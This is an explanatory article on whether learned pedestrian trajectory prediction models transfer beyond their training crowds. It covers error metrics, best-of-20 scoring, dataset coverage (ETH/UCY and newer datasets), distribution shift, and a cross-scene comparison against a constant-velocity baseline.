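# Do learned models of pedestrian motion work outside the crowds they were trained on?

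## What these models predict and what can change between settings

Pedestrian trajectory prediction means forecasting a person's next positions from their recent positions and those of the people nearby. Early methods used hand-written rules of motion, but since the mid-2010s most researchers have instead trained neural networks on recorded tracks. In *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction*, Finet, Da Silva Martins and colleagues (2025) counted 4,972 publications on the topic on Google Scholar between 2020 and 2025. Researchers still rely most on ETH/UCY for testing, which contains under an hour of outdoor recordings from five scenes, and then propose their models for robots, vehicles and crowd management elsewhere.

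A model's source setting is the place and population it learned from, and its target setting is the place and population it will be used for. Anyone deploying the model needs to know exactly what it predicts before judging whether its accuracy will carry over from the source setting to the target setting.

### The task and its users

In the usual set-up, each person is a point with a position in metres every 0.4 seconds. The model receives eight positions (3.2 seconds) and predicts the next twelve (4.8 seconds). At an ordinary walking pace of 1.25 metres per second, a person covers six metres in the predicted period. Many models also receive the neighbours' tracks over the same 3.2 seconds, and some receive a map or image of the scene. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) defines the problem as finding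 the model that gives the highest probability to a person's true future path, given the motion histories of everyone present. The paper's networks output the displacement from each step to the next, and adding these up gives the path.

A mobile robot in a corridor plans its route around the forecast routes of the people there. If someone stops when the forecast was that they would keep walking, the robot may run into them. A less serious failure is for the robot to hesitate or block the way, which is why Finet and colleagues want evaluators to count deadlocks, oscillations and human interventions. Errors are more dangerous with a vehicle, and the distances are longer. A car at 30 km/h covers 40 metres in 4.8 seconds, so failing to predict that a pedestrian will step off the kerb can leave it too little distance to brake, while a false alarm makes it brake hard unnecessarily.

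Korbmacher, Dang and Tordeux (2023), in *Predicting pedestrian trajectories at different densities*, list the design of events and buildings, especially for evacuation, among the uses of these predictions. For a planner sizing an exit, a small error in everyone's walking speed is much worse than a wrong prediction about which side of a pillar one visitor passes, because it changes the predicted number of people who get through the door each minute. The planner may not discover the error until the building is full.

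### Scoring a forecast

Nearly all published results use two numbers. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between predicted and true positions over the forecast, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step. For one person and T predicted steps, with ŷ for predicted and y for true positions:

$$\mathrm{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}_t-y_t\rVert \qquad\qquad \mathrm{FDE}=\lVert \hat{y}_T-y_T\rVert$$

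The test then averages these errors over all the people in it. For example, a model might forecast the next three steps of a woman who has been walking in a straight line at half a metre per step, and predict that she will carry on. She keeps her forward pace but drifts to one side, so she is 0 m, 0.3 m and 0.6 m off the line at the three steps. Her ADE is 0.3 m and her FDE is 0.6 m.

The forecast in that example is the constant-velocity baseline, the untrained forecast that each person keeps their latest speed and direction. It takes the displacement between the last two observed positions and repeats it twelve times:

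$$\hat{y}_{t}=p_{0}+t\,(p_{0}-p_{-1}),\qquad t=1,\dots,12$$

Here p₀ is the latest observed position and p₋₁ the one before it. The baseline has no parameters and ignores neighbours and older history. It also doesn't smooth out tracking noise, so a 5 cm error in the latest position alone moves the final predicted point by 65 cm. Even so, it has beaten several trained networks on the standard benchmark, and there is little reason to use a model that can't beat it in the target setting.

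A single forecast has an awkward property when a person has two sensible options. Suppose half the walkers who meet a bollard pass it on the left and half on the right. A network that minimises its average squared distance from the truth will settle on the middle, which is the bollard. Gupta, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Social GAN*, therefore built a network that generates many possible futures, and they scored it on the best one. That practice has since become standard. In best-of-20 scoring a model makes 20 forecasts per person and only the one closest to the truth counts:

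$$\mathrm{minADE}_{20}=\min_{k=1,\dots,20}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}^{(k)}_t-y_t\rVert$$

A second forecast for the woman who drifts sideways might bend with her and miss by 0 m, 0.1 m and 0.1 m. Its ADE would be about 0.07 m, which would also be the best-of-two score. The average ADE over the two forecasts would be 0.18 m.

Gupta and colleagues' results allow an estimate of how much of a published improvement comes from the scoring. One version of their network, whose training did not encourage varied outputs, had an ADE of 0.74 m when they drew a single forecast and 0.67 m when they drew 20 and kept the best. Training the network on its best forecast alone reduced the ADE further, to 0.58 m. Schöller and colleagues changed the direction of the constant-velocity baseline by a random angle (with a standard deviation of 25 degrees), drew 20 forecasts and kept the best. The ADE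 fell from 0.39 m to 0.28 m and the FDE from 0.83 m to 0.56 m, although the random angles added no information about how people walk.

Nobody can pick the best forecast while the robot is moving. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026), a study of drivers, averages the error over all 20 forecasts for this reason. *On Improving Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with CVAE* (2026) keeps best-of-20 scoring but notes that it favours models that spread their forecasts. Finet and colleagues prefer to plot the score against the number of forecasts, with attention to the number a robot's planner can handle, perhaps five. They add that choosing the best forecast separately for each person can produce a crowd that the model never predicted as a whole. Best-of-20 results are still useful for comparing designs, but they underestimate the error that a robot or vehicle will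 face.

### From hand-written rules to diffusion models

The best-known of the hand-written rules is the social force model, which Dirk Helbing and Péter Molnár set out in 1995 in *Social Force Model for Pedestrian Dynamics*. A walker's acceleration is a sum of terms:

$$\frac{dv}{dt}=\frac{v^{0}-v}{\tau}+\text{repulsion from other walkers}+\text{repulsion from obstacles}$$

The first term pulls the current velocity v towards the preferred velocity v⁰ over a reaction time τ. Korbmacher and colleagues use a form in which the repulsion fades exponentially with distance. *Self-Organization Phenomena in Pedestrian Crowds* describes the forces as the walker's own motivation to speed up, slow down or turn, not as physical pushes.

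Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance (ORCA) works with velocities instead of forces. For each neighbour, it extends the walker's and the neighbour's paths in straight lines and rules out velocities that would lead to a collision within a set time. The walker then takes the remaining velocity closest to the preferred one, and the model repeats the calculation about every hundredth of a second. Both ORCA and the social force model have a few parameters with plain meanings, such as reaction time, that an engineer can refit to a new site.

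Social LSTM, which Alexandre Alahi and colleagues published in 2016, started the shift to learned networks. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a track one position at a time and keeps a running summary of it as a list of numbers, which it uses to predict future positions. Social LSTM places a grid around each walker and pools the summaries of the neighbours inside it, so each person's forecast can depend on the people nearby. Wong and Zou (2026), in *From State of THE ART to Human Prediction Algorithms*, object that this pooling smooths away differences in how individuals respond to each other. Later designs made the influences more selective. Graph networks, for example, treat people as nodes and learn how strongly each pair is connected.

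A second line of work predicts many possible paths for each pedestrian. Social GAN trains a path generator against a second network, which is trained to distinguish generated paths from real ones. Conditional variational autoencoders draw a random code and decode it, together with the observed track, into a path. Some of them pick an end point first and then fill in the path to it, which gives tidy paths, but any error in the end point carries over into the path.

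Transformers compare all time steps and all people directly instead of processing the sequence step by step. Their attention mechanism learns which time steps and people matter for each forecast, but the computation required grows with the square of the number of items compared. *ART* (2026) is a current pedestrian transformer. Mamba, another recent family of models, needs computation proportional to the length of the sequence. *Real-Time Human Trajectory Prediction from RGB-D for Mobile Robots Using Bi-Mamba* (2026) reports an ADE of 0.29 m and an FDE of 0.51 m on ETH/UCY with a single forecast. When a person turns sharply, its model predicts the initial direction correctly but then rounds off the corner.

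To train a diffusion model, the developer adds random noise to real paths and the network learns to remove it. To make a forecast, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until it has a path that fits the observed track. Different starting noise produces a different path. The many steps make forecasting slow. The model in *Agent-Centric Social Trajectory Prediction* (2026) takes 50 per forecast. *Collaborative-Distilled Diffusion Models (CDDM) for Accelerated and Lightweight Trajectory Prediction* (2025) trains a small, fast model to imitate a large one. On ETH/UCY, the Agent-Centric model scores 0.20 m ADE and 0.32 m FDE, best of 20. *Controllable Crowd Generation through World-Model Planning* (2026), whose main purpose is to simulate crowds, gets almost the same result, 0.21 m and 0.31 m.

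The diffusion and Mamba scores aren't directly comparable, because only the diffusion score is a best-of-20. It is fairer to compare each model with the constant-velocity baseline. With a single forecast, the baseline had an ADE of 0.39 m in 2019, against 0.29 m for the Mamba model. With 20 tilted forecasts, it had 0.28 m, against 0.20 m for the diffusion model. The learned models therefore improve on an untrained rule by roughly 8 to 10 cm over a forecast of nearly five seconds. Even that range is approximate, because research groups don't all cut the recordings into test tracks in the same way. The leading networks often differ by a few centimetres, and Finet and colleagues doubt that such rankings are reliable once there is sensor noise.

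For transfer to a new place, what a model's parameters represent matters more. A social force model has a reaction time that researchers can measure again, while a network has many coefficients with no physical meaning, all fitted to the source setting. Wong and Zou, who build these networks, think most of them learn the distribution of the data rather than the reasons people move as they do.

### Two ways a new setting can differ

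Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. Write x for the observed motion and surroundings, and y for the future path. The data from any setting then have a joint distribution that splits into two factors:

$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$$

The factor p(x) describes which situations occur and how often, and p(y|x) describes what people do next in a given situation. Either can change between settings. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) lists unfamiliar road geometries, varying traffic densities and shifting driving norms among the conditions a self-driving car may meet. Changes in geometry and density mostly affect p(x), while changes in norms affect p(y|x).

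An example of a change in p(x) is moving a model trained on a campus to a hospital entrance, where people walk more slowly and stand closer together. Slow walkers at both sites step aside in the same way when they meet someone head-on, but the campus had few slow walkers, so the network had few examples to learn from. An evaluator can detect this change before making any forecasts by comparing walking speeds and distances between neighbours at the two sites. The error may also rise regardless of how the model was trained if people at the new site turn more often, because their paths are then harder for any model to predict.

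Suppose two people approach each other in a corridor three metres wide, at the same speed and four metres apart. In the source setting each steps 0.4 m to their own right, and in the target setting each steps 0.4 m to their own left. The input x is the same in both settings, but the response y differs, so a model trained in the source setting is wrong by 0.8 m sideways. A robot that relies on it will move to its own right to let the person pass, which is where the person is going. People also move differently when a robot is present, as Finet and colleagues note, and how they move depends on what the robot looks like and does. If a model treats the robot as another walker, the positions it receives will resemble its training data, but people will respond differently.

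Inputs alone can't reveal a change of this kind. In the corridor, the speeds, the gap and the walls are the same at both sites up to the moment of the forecast, so any statistic computed from them is the same too. The evaluator has to wait 4.8 seconds and see where people went. In a continuous recording, the leftward steps eventually appear among the inputs, because the future path at one moment is the observed path at a later one. But they look much like the effect of an obstacle that pushes everyone to the left. To tell the two apart, the evaluator needs pairs of x and y from both sites, so that they can compare what people did next in similar situations.

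The split also depends on what the evaluator includes in x. Suppose a kiosk is added to the middle of a plaza and the model receives only tracks, with no map. People approaching along the same path now detour where they used to walk straight on, so p(y|x) has changed for this model, even though people walk round obstacles as they always did. An evaluator needs to include the layout in x before concluding that pedestrians' behaviour has changed.

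Best-of-20 scoring can almost completely hide a change in behaviour. If the model in the corridor sends 18 of its forecasts to the right and two to the left, its score will be nearly as good where everyone steps left, because only the closest forecast counts and one of the two will be close to the actual path. But 18 of the 20 forecasts that the robot's planner receives will still be on the wrong side.

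## Comparing the training data with the place of use

Before running the model, an evaluator can learn a good deal by writing a one-page profile of how the source and target settings differ. Half of the page describes the recordings: country, type of venue, hours, weather, camera, and whatever is known about the people in them. The other half gives measurements of how people moved, computed the same way for both places. The target's measurements come from a short pilot recording, and the evaluator can later use statistical tests to check whether the differences are larger than chance would produce. The page should end with a list of things that happen often in the target setting but rarely or never appear in the training data.

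### What the standard recordings contain

ETH/UCY joins two older datasets. Peng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pedestrian–Vehicle Interaction Benchmark and Annotation Framework for Unstructured Scenes*, list ETH as Swiss and UCY as Cypriot, both from fixed cameras. The ETH footage shows people outside a hotel and a light-rail station, and the two Zara scenes in UCY show people passing the door of a clothes shop, according to *Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Based on Social Interactions Learning With Random Weights* (2025). The fifth scene, Univ, is on a university campus. Korbmacher and colleagues give these figures, with density in people per square metre:

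| Scene | Country | People | Average density | Highest density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | Switzerland | 365 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Hotel | Switzerland | 420 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Zara 1 | Cyprus | 148 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Zara 2 | Cyprus | 204 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Univ | Cyprus | 434 | 0.38 | 0.52 |

The total is 1,571 people, though this count is slightly uncertain. The two ETH rows add up to 785, but the same paper's text and *OpenTraj*, a public collection of these datasets with tools for analysing them, both list 750 tracks for ETH.

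Nobody chose the people in the training data to represent pedestrians in general. In *Crowds by example*, Lerner, Chrysanthou and Lischinski (2007) wanted real tracks for crowd simulation. Their method searches a library of these tracks for a situation similar to the simulated walker's and copies what the real person did. The library has to cover varied situations, but it doesn't matter much who was recorded in them.

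The Stanford Drone Dataset (2016) is larger. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AdapTraj*, cut it into 35,634 sequences, compared with 3,856 for ETH and UCY together. However, it covers a single American campus, filmed from the air, and Stanford describes it as containing cyclists, skateboarders, cars, buses and golf carts as well as pedestrians. An evaluator should check whether the developer removed the cyclists before training, because otherwise the "walking speeds" in the source column will include people on bicycles.

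Positions alone don't reveal anyone's age or whether they use a wheelchair, so we mostly have to infer who is missing from the data. The documentation does show that none of the ETH/UCY scenes is a festival or a station hall, and that none gets much above one person per two square metres. A reasonable guess is that campus footage contains few children and few people over 70. Even if wheelchair users were there in normal numbers, there would probably be too few to learn from. If one pedestrian in 200 used a wheelchair, 1,571 people would include about eight. UCY dates from 2007 or earlier, so hardly anyone in it can have been looking at a smartphone while walking.

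### Measuring how people move

For the second half of the profile, the most useful starting point is still the set of indicators that Amirian et al. (2020) assembled for OpenTraj. They cut tracks into pieces of 4.8 seconds, the usual forecast length, and drop pieces shorter than one metre. Take a piece with positions q₀ to qₙ, and let vₜ be the speed at each step. Three of the measures describe a person's own motion:

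$$\text{mean speed}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}v_t \qquad \text{speed range}=\max_t v_t-\min_t v_t$$

$$\text{path efficiency}=\frac{\lVert q_n-q_0\rVert}{\sum_{t=1}^{n}\lVert q_t-q_{t-1}\rVert}$$

Path efficiency is the straight-line distance divided by the distance walked. Someone who walks four metres, turns a right angle and walks two more has an efficiency of 4.47/6, or about 0.75. Deviation from a straight line can be measured separately, as the angle between the starting direction and the direction from the start to a later position. For the same walker, the final angle is 27 degrees. A person who steps round a puddle and returns to their line has an efficiency below 1 but a final angle of zero, so both measures are worth recording. If a piece of a trajectory has an efficiency of 1 and a speed range of zero, the constant-velocity baseline predicts it perfectly, and a trained network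 cannot improve on the prediction.

The measures of interaction ask what would happen if two people kept going as they are. Let r be the neighbour's position relative to the walker and w the neighbour's relative velocity. The closest approach is the smallest distance the pair would reach:

$$d_{\min}=\lVert r+t^{*}w\rVert,\qquad t^{*}=\max\left(0,\,-\frac{r\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^{2}}\right)$$

Time-to-collision treats each person as a disc of radius R and solves for the moment when the discs touch:

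$$\tau=\frac{-\,r\cdot w-\sqrt{(r\cdot w)^{2}-\lVert w\rVert^{2}\left(\lVert r\rVert^{2}-4R^{2}\right)}}{\lVert w\rVert^{2}}$$

If the square root has no real value, or τ is negative, the two people aren't on a collision course. Suppose two people walk towards each other at 1.25 m/s each, starting six metres apart along the path and 0.4 m apart sideways. Their centres would be closest after 2.4 seconds, at 0.4 m apart. If each person has a radius of 0.3 m, they would touch after 2.2 seconds. In practice one of them steps aside well before that, and a network can only learn how people do this from recordings with plenty of such encounters.

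Local density counts each neighbour as one person spread over a patch of width σ:

$$\rho(q)=\sum_{j}\frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^{2}}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert q-q_j\rVert^{2}}{2\sigma^{2}}\right)$$

Global density is the number of people in view divided by the area of the scene. It can be low while local density is high, as when forty people queue at one ticket machine in an otherwise empty hall.

Conditional entropy measures how uncertain the future path y remains once the observed path x is known:

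$$H(Y\mid X)=-\iint p(x,y)\,\log p(y\mid x)\,dx\,dy$$

The evaluator estimates this entropy by collecting trajectory pieces with similar beginnings and measuring how far their endings spread. If everyone who comes through a door goes straight on, the entropy is low. If half of them turn left and half turn right, it rises by one bit. Only this measure, of those described here, requires the outcome as well as the input. It still can't detect a change of custom, because the entropy is the same whether everybody steps right or everybody steps left.

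The OpenTraj results are a concern for anyone with a busy site, because the recorded crowds are mostly sparse. Global density is mostly below 0.1 people per square metre, which leaves each person more than ten square metres. Mean speeds mostly lie between 1.0 and 1.5 m/s, and the data contain few strong interactions. A network can score well on such a crowd by smoothly continuing people's paths, so its score depends very little on what it has learned about avoiding others.

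Hug, Becker and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the Complexity of Standard Benchmarking Datasets for Long-Term Human Trajectory Prediction*, align pieces of trajectory by rotating, shifting and scaling them, then sort them into a small number of typical patterns, such as steady walking, curving, speeding up and slowing down. They judge a dataset's complexity by how a simple predictor's performance changes as they add patterns to the predictor's training data. An evaluator could use this sorting to find patterns that occur in the target data but not in the source data. But the scaling removes differences in overall speed, so the method would miss the slower walkers at a hospital entrance and can only supplement the simpler measures.

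### Why published figures disagree

It's tempting to fill in the source column from published tables. That is a mistake, because the same words stand for different calculations.

Density figures depend on how they are measured. All five averages from Korbmacher and colleagues are between 0.13 and 0.38 people per square metre, while most datasets in OpenTraj stay below 0.1. One likely reason is the area used. Twelve people in a 300-square-metre plaza have a density of 0.04, but if they all keep to a 60-square-metre path and an analyst measures only the path, the density is 0.2. The averaging method also matters. If a 50-square-metre scene holds two people half the time and ten the other half, the average over time is 0.12, but the average over people is 0.17 because most of them are there in the crowded half. Local density also depends on the chosen smoothing width, σ. A single neighbour one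 metre away adds 0.10 if σ is 1 m and 0.035 if σ is 2 m.

In *Adaptive Trajectory Prediction via Transferable GNN*, Xu, Wang and colleagues give average velocities of 0.437 for the ETH scene, 0.178 for Hotel and 0.205 to 0.369 for the rest, all labelled m/s. That label can't be right if OpenTraj's speeds are. At 0.178 m/s a person covers 85 cm in 4.8 seconds, so Amirian et al. would have discarded the average Hotel trajectory piece as too short. The numbers may instead be metres per 0.4-second step. Dividing by 0.4 gives 0.45 to 1.09 m/s, which is much closer to the OpenTraj range. People standing still might explain the remaining difference, since OpenTraj mostly leaves them out.

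The paper uses these figures to argue that the scenes differ greatly, since the average speed at ETH is more than twice that at Hotel. If the units are wrong in the same way for both scenes, the ratio still holds. But it doesn't establish that people walk faster at ETH, because the average at Hotel would also be lower if more people there were standing and waiting.

Xu and colleagues list 24,334 pedestrians for Univ, while Korbmacher and colleagues count 434. The larger number is 947 sequences times an average of 25.7 people, so it counts a person once for every overlapping sequence they appear in. The difference matters to an evaluator who wants to know how many different people a model has learned from.

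In *AdapTraj*, Qian and colleagues report velocities separately for the horizontal and vertical axes, without units, and point out that people in one dataset, SYI, move about 26 times as fast on the vertical axis as people in another, L-CAS. People in SYI mostly walk along that axis, so the ratio depends partly on how the coordinates are oriented. Combining the two axes reduces it to about ten, which is still a large difference.

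A reliable way to compare the two settings is to run one script over the raw positions from both, using the same area, time step and rule for people standing still.

### An example: a campus and a railway concourse

Suppose a robot company wants to use a model trained on a campus dataset in a railway concourse. The numbers in this example are invented. For each measure, the evaluator finds the range that contains the middle 98% of campus pieces, then counts how many concourse pieces fall outside it. If the two places were alike, about 2% of the concourse pieces would fall outside the range.

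| Measure, per 4.8-second piece | Campus, middle 98% | Concourse, middle 98% | Concourse pieces outside campus range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean speed (m/s) | 0.5–1.9 | 0.3–2.4 | 9% |
| Speed range (m/s) | 0.1–0.9 | 0.1–1.6 | 12% |
| Path efficiency | 0.80–1.00 | 0.55–1.00 | 8% |
| Final angle off starting direction | 0–35° | 0–40° | 3% |
| Local density (people per m²) | 0.02–0.45 | 0.05–1.30 | 31% |

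Below the table, the evaluator notes differences that don't fit in it. The campus videos were filmed at weekday lunchtimes during term, while the concourse is open from five in the morning until midnight. About 28% of people in the concourse are standing still at any moment, under the departure board or beside their luggage, compared with 6% on the campus. The developer deleted the stationary people from the campus data before training. Suitcases, children and wheelchair users are common in the concourse, but nobody knows how many appear in the campus videos.

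Comparing one row at a time can also miss combinations that are absent from the training data, even when each value is within its range. The campus has fast walkers, and it has spells at 0.4 people per square metre, but the fast walkers cross when the plaza is nearly empty. In the concourse, 5% of pieces are both fast and crowded, because people run for trains. The evaluator can find such cases by plotting two measures against each other, starting with speed and density.

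The profile ends with a list of cases for the evaluator to score separately: local density above 0.45, abrupt changes of speed, winding paths, very slow and very fast walkers, people standing still, and people hurrying through a crowd. Luggage, children and wheelchair users are recorded as unknown. The final angle is not on the list because 3% is close to what one would expect anyway. The list doesn't prove that the model will fail in these cases, and it may fail in others. Scoring them separately keeps an average from hiding the results for the third of the concourse that is too crowded.

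Real station data are available to replace invented data. Wang and colleagues list a 33-minute indoor recording from New York's Grand Central Station with more than 10,000 tracks, over six times the number of people in ETH/UCY. ATR's dataset of pedestrian tracks with group annotations includes corridors between an Osaka shopping centre and the railway station.

### How far newer datasets widen the coverage

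Large datasets existed long before 2025. *NeMo-map* (2025) describes the ATC recordings as covering about 900 square metres of a Japanese shopping mall from nine in the morning to nine at night on 92 days, and its experiments used only the first four. The recommended part of Carnegie Mellon University's *TBD Pedestrian Dataset* has 626 minutes of recordings and 10,300 people. But each dataset comes from a single site, so recording there for longer wouldn't add data from other kinds of places.

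*Pedestrian Trajectory Dataset of Public European Squares* (Wolff, Perry and colleagues, 2026) provides the biggest recent increase in the number of places. It contains about 348,000 tracks from 39 squares, extracted from 193 hours of public webcam video, roughly 200 times the length of ETH/UCY. Each square has four half-hour recordings from June 2024, three on weekdays (morning, noon and evening) and one on a Saturday. This main set avoids rain, markets and parades. A further set covers four of the squares between March and June 2025 in different weather. The dataset therefore covers European squares well on dry, ordinary days, but it does not cover winter.

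The number of tracks is also much larger than the number of people. When Wolff and colleagues checked 200 tracks by eye, 9% followed something that wasn't a person, such as a tree or a statue. Of the tracks of moving pedestrians, 56.5% were complete, but no track of a person sitting or standing was, so someone on a bench may be recorded as several short tracks. Position accuracy also varies between squares. The average error was 0.3 m on a square in Zlín, where the paving forms a grid that helps with measurement, and 2.58 m on one in Ozorków. Data like that from Ozorków is accurate enough for counting people but not for ranking current models, which have average errors of around 0.3 m on ETH/UCY.

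Peng and colleagues instead sought varied conditions. Their dataset, PINNS, released in May 2026, draws on more than 6,000 minutes of surveillance video from four scenes in different regions, including crossroads in Wyoming and Tokyo and a street in Surat Thani, Thailand. It includes snow, rain and darkness, and it concentrates on pedestrians mixing with vehicles, which ETH/UCY lacks. After selecting the busy stretches, they annotated only 189 vehicles and 457 pedestrians, less than a third of the number of pedestrians in ETH/UCY. At 30 positions a second, the 180,344 pedestrian positions amount to about 100 minutes of walking in total, or an average of 13 seconds per person.

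The distance between pedestrians and vehicles differed from place to place. At the crossroads, the closest distance between a pedestrian and a vehicle was most often between 3 and 8 m, with Tokyo towards the lower end. In the Thai street, people and vehicles came much closer. Peng and colleagues attribute the differences to geometry, traffic rules and social norms, but there are too few scenes to separate the effects of these three. The Wyoming crossroads also can't be taken to represent America as a whole.

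Peng and colleagues also trained an established network, Trajectron++, on PINNS and got an ADE of 0.96 m for pedestrians, compared with published values of 0.22 to 0.71 m on the ETH/UCY scenes. They take the higher error as a sign of harder, more complex behaviour. That may well be right, but the network had few people to learn from, and the positions have a mean error of 0.28 m because the cameras were uncalibrated. They expect this position error to shift neighbouring points together and leave relative motion intact. Since they trained and tested on the same dataset, the higher ADE isn't evidence of a transfer gap. They also left out stationary objects, which matters to vehicle developers, who will want examples of people waiting at the kerb.

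*ACME* (July 2026) helps with that last omission. It combines recordings from several countries. Its pedestrians have the lowest average speed of the datasets it compares, because so many of them are standing still. It also reports that how people navigate differs between countries.

Dense crowds are still the least covered in the available data. Someone evaluating a model for a festival has recordings from laboratory corridors at the Jülich research centre and from a 9 m by 6.5 m area of Lyon's 2022 Festival of Lights. *Social LSTM with Dynamic Occupancy Modeling for Realistic Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2025) reports densities of up to 2.2 people per square metre in the Lyon area.

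## Testing a model in a setting it was not trained on

A profile lists the differences between two settings but not how much error they will cause. To measure that error, the evaluator has to run the model on people from a place it wasn't trained on. Published tests vary a lot in how different that place is from the training settings.

### Four ways to divide the data

Randomly splitting one recording into training and test data is the weakest test. Researchers usually cut recordings into windows of 20 positions, eight observed and twelve to predict, and start a new window at every step. Suppose a developer trains on a random 80% of the windows and tests on the rest. A typical test window shares 19 of its 20 positions with each of the windows just before and after it, and there is a 96% chance that at least one of those two is in the training data. A network can then score well by memorizing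 the paths of people in the training data. It is better to train on the first part of the recording, test on a later part and drop anyone who appears in both. Even then, the result only applies to new people in the same place.

Most studies using ETH/UCY train a network on four of the five scenes and test its forecasts on the fifth, repeating this until each scene has been the test scene once. *TRAJEVO* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2025) lists best-of-20 results from this design. Social-STGCNN, a graph network from 2020, has an average ADE of 0.44 m, and MoFlow, a 2025 network that generates a path in a single step, has 0.20 m. The design is a fair test of whether a model works in a new place similar to its training scenes. It can't show which of the four training scenes helped, and all five scenes come from two countries.

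Training a model on one scene and testing it on another gives a separate result for each pair of scenes. If every model does badly on the same test scene, that scene is probably hard to predict. If a model trained on one scene does badly on all the others, the problem is more likely to be in its training data. But a single scene contains few people, so some of the error may come from a shortage of data rather than from the change of scene.

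The test closest to deployment is to train a model on one dataset and test it on another, because the country, camera, tracking method and type of crowd can all change at once. When several of these change together, a bad result doesn't show which one caused it. A good result also applies only to those two datasets, so a model trained in Zurich that predicts well on a Californian campus may still fail in a railway concourse.

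### The transfer gap

Suppose a model has an error of 0.4 m where it was trained and 0.7 m at a new site. The error may be higher only because people at the new site are harder to predict. If a model trained at the new site also had an error of 0.7 m, the extra 0.3 m would not be due to the first model having been trained elsewhere.

The transfer gap takes this into account. It is a model's error in the target setting minus the error of the same design trained in that setting. Write E_T(f_S) for the error in target T of a model trained in source S:

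$$G(S\to T)=E_T(f_S)-E_T(f_T)$$

The rise in error from source to target, which many papers report instead, is the sum of this gap and the difference in difficulty between the two settings:

$$E_T(f_S)-E_S(f_S)=G(S\to T)+\big[E_T(f_T)-E_S(f_S)\big]$$

A study of road traffic shows how much the second term can matter. Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, trained three networks on Argoverse 2 and tested them on Waymo Open Motion, then did the reverse. Both are large datasets for self-driving research. The networks observed five seconds and forecast 4.1 seconds. Yao and colleagues report the rise in error, but they also give each network's error when trained in the target dataset, so it's possible to work out the transfer gap. These are the figures for a single forecast, as ADE in metres:

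| Network | Argoverse to Waymo: rise | Argoverse to Waymo: gap | Waymo to Argoverse: rise | Waymo to Argoverse: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EP-Q | −0.02 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| QCNet | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Forecast-MAE | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.63 |

EP-Q's transfer gap is almost the same in both directions, but it transfers perfectly in one and badly in the other if judged by the rise. The rise differs because Waymo is easier to predict. When trained and tested on the same dataset, EP-Q has an error of 0.82 m on Waymo and 1.16 m on Argoverse.

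Yao and colleagues had expected training on Waymo to transfer better, because it provided 472,235 training samples against 199,908 from Argoverse. Measured by the gap, Forecast-MAE did transfer better from Waymo, but QCNet transferred much worse and EP-Q about the same. The QCNet result is hard to interpret, because the researchers had to simplify the Waymo scenes for it to stay within memory limits. They also suspect that they made Waymo easier by lengthening its observed period from 1.1 to 5 seconds, which may have moved many of the difficult turns and stops out of the part the networks had to forecast.

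If the reference model learns from 20 minutes of pilot video while the source model learned from 20 hours, the reference may be the worse of the two, and the gap will then be small or negative even if the settings differ. An evaluator can separate the effect of the place from that of the amount of data by training a second copy of the source model on an equally small sample of the source data. Where there is too little target data to train any model, the constant-velocity baseline is a rough substitute for the reference, since it also does worse in places where people are hard to predict.

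### Twenty pairs of scenes

In 2022, Xu and colleagues published what is still the most complete set of results for training on one scene and testing on another. They treated each ETH/UCY scene as a separate setting, which gives 20 pairs of training and test scenes, and ran five existing networks on every pair with best-of-20 scoring. Social-STGCNN and SGCN, both graph networks, did best, with an average ADE of 1.22 m. The other three averaged 1.25 to 1.38 m.

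The table gives every result for Social-STGCNN, as ADE / FDE in metres. The last two rows are for comparison. The constant-velocity row gives only the ADE, which comes from Zhao and colleagues and uses one forecast per person. The bottom row is an estimate of the error from forecasting that nobody moves. It uses the average speeds that Xu and colleagues published, assuming these are in metres per 0.4-second step.

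| Trained on | Tested on ETH | Hotel | Univ | Zara 1 | Zara 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | – | 1.83 / 3.24 | 1.58 / 2.86 | 1.30 / 2.53 | 1.31 / 2.43 |
| Hotel | 3.02 / 5.16 | – | 1.38 / 2.51 | 2.63 / 4.86 | 1.58 / 2.88 |
| Univ | 1.16 / 2.30 | 0.70 / 1.34 | – | 0.82 / 1.74 | 0.54 / 1.10 |
| Zara 1 | 1.04 / 2.21 | 1.05 / 1.99 | 0.73 / 1.41 | – | 0.47 / 0.88 |
| Zara 2 | 0.98 / 2.10 | 1.09 / 2.05 | 0.74 / 1.47 | 0.50 / 1.01 | – |
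| Constant velocity (ADE only) | 1.01 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Nobody moves (estimate) | 2.8 / 5.2 | 1.2 / 2.1 | 1.3 / 2.5 | 2.4 / 4.4 | 1.3 / 2.5 |

The choice of training scene mattered far more than the choice of network. Social-STGCNN had an average error of about 0.8 m when trained on Univ or either Zara scene, 1.5 m when trained on ETH and 2.15 m when trained on Hotel. Training on one Zara scene and testing on the other, which has similar surroundings, gave an error of about 0.5 m whichever scene was used for training. When trained on Hotel and tested on ETH, all five networks had errors of more than 3 m.

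On all four targets, the network trained on Hotel did about as badly as a forecast that everyone stands still, or slightly worse, even though it was scored only on the best of its 20 forecasts. This may be because many people in the Hotel recording were standing around.

The constant-velocity row is the strongest evidence against the networks. A single untrained forecast had a lower ADE than the best of Social-STGCNN's 20 in 19 of the 20 pairs, and the exception, Zara 2 to ETH, was close. The results come from two papers, and the tracks may have been prepared differently in each. But the constant-velocity average here is 0.52 m, while Schöller and colleagues measured 0.39 m, so if anything these figures understate the baseline's accuracy.

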